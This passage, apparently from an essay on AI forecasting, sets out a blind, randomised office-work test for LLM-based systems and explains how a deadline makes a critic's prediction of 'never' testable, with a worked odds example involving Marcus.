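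- The system can be any product built around a network that first learned to predict text. Later training with rewards is allowed, and so are general tools and memory, but not software written for the test.
- The work consists of 200 office assignments that each take an experienced employee one or two days. The organisers draw them at random from the records of several companies after the system's release.
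- Managers judge the results without knowing whether an employee or the system produced them.
- The system passes if managers accept its work at least as often as the employees' work, and if it costs no more.

Without a deadline, a forecast of "never" can be proved wrong but not right, so only the critic can lose. With a deadline, continued failure can count as evidence for the critic. Suppose the critic and an optimist choose the end of 2028, and the critic gives the system a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by then, while the optimist gives it 70 per cent. If the system passes, the odds in favour of the optimist's view rise by a factor of 70/5, or 14. If it does not, the odds in favour of the critic's view rise by a factor of 95/30, or about 3.

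Marcus would also have to agree beforehand that an LLM that writes and runs its own programs still counts as an LLM. Otherwise, if a successor to the agents of 2025 passed, he could call it the hybrid he has long favoured, even though he dismissed those agents as "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools".
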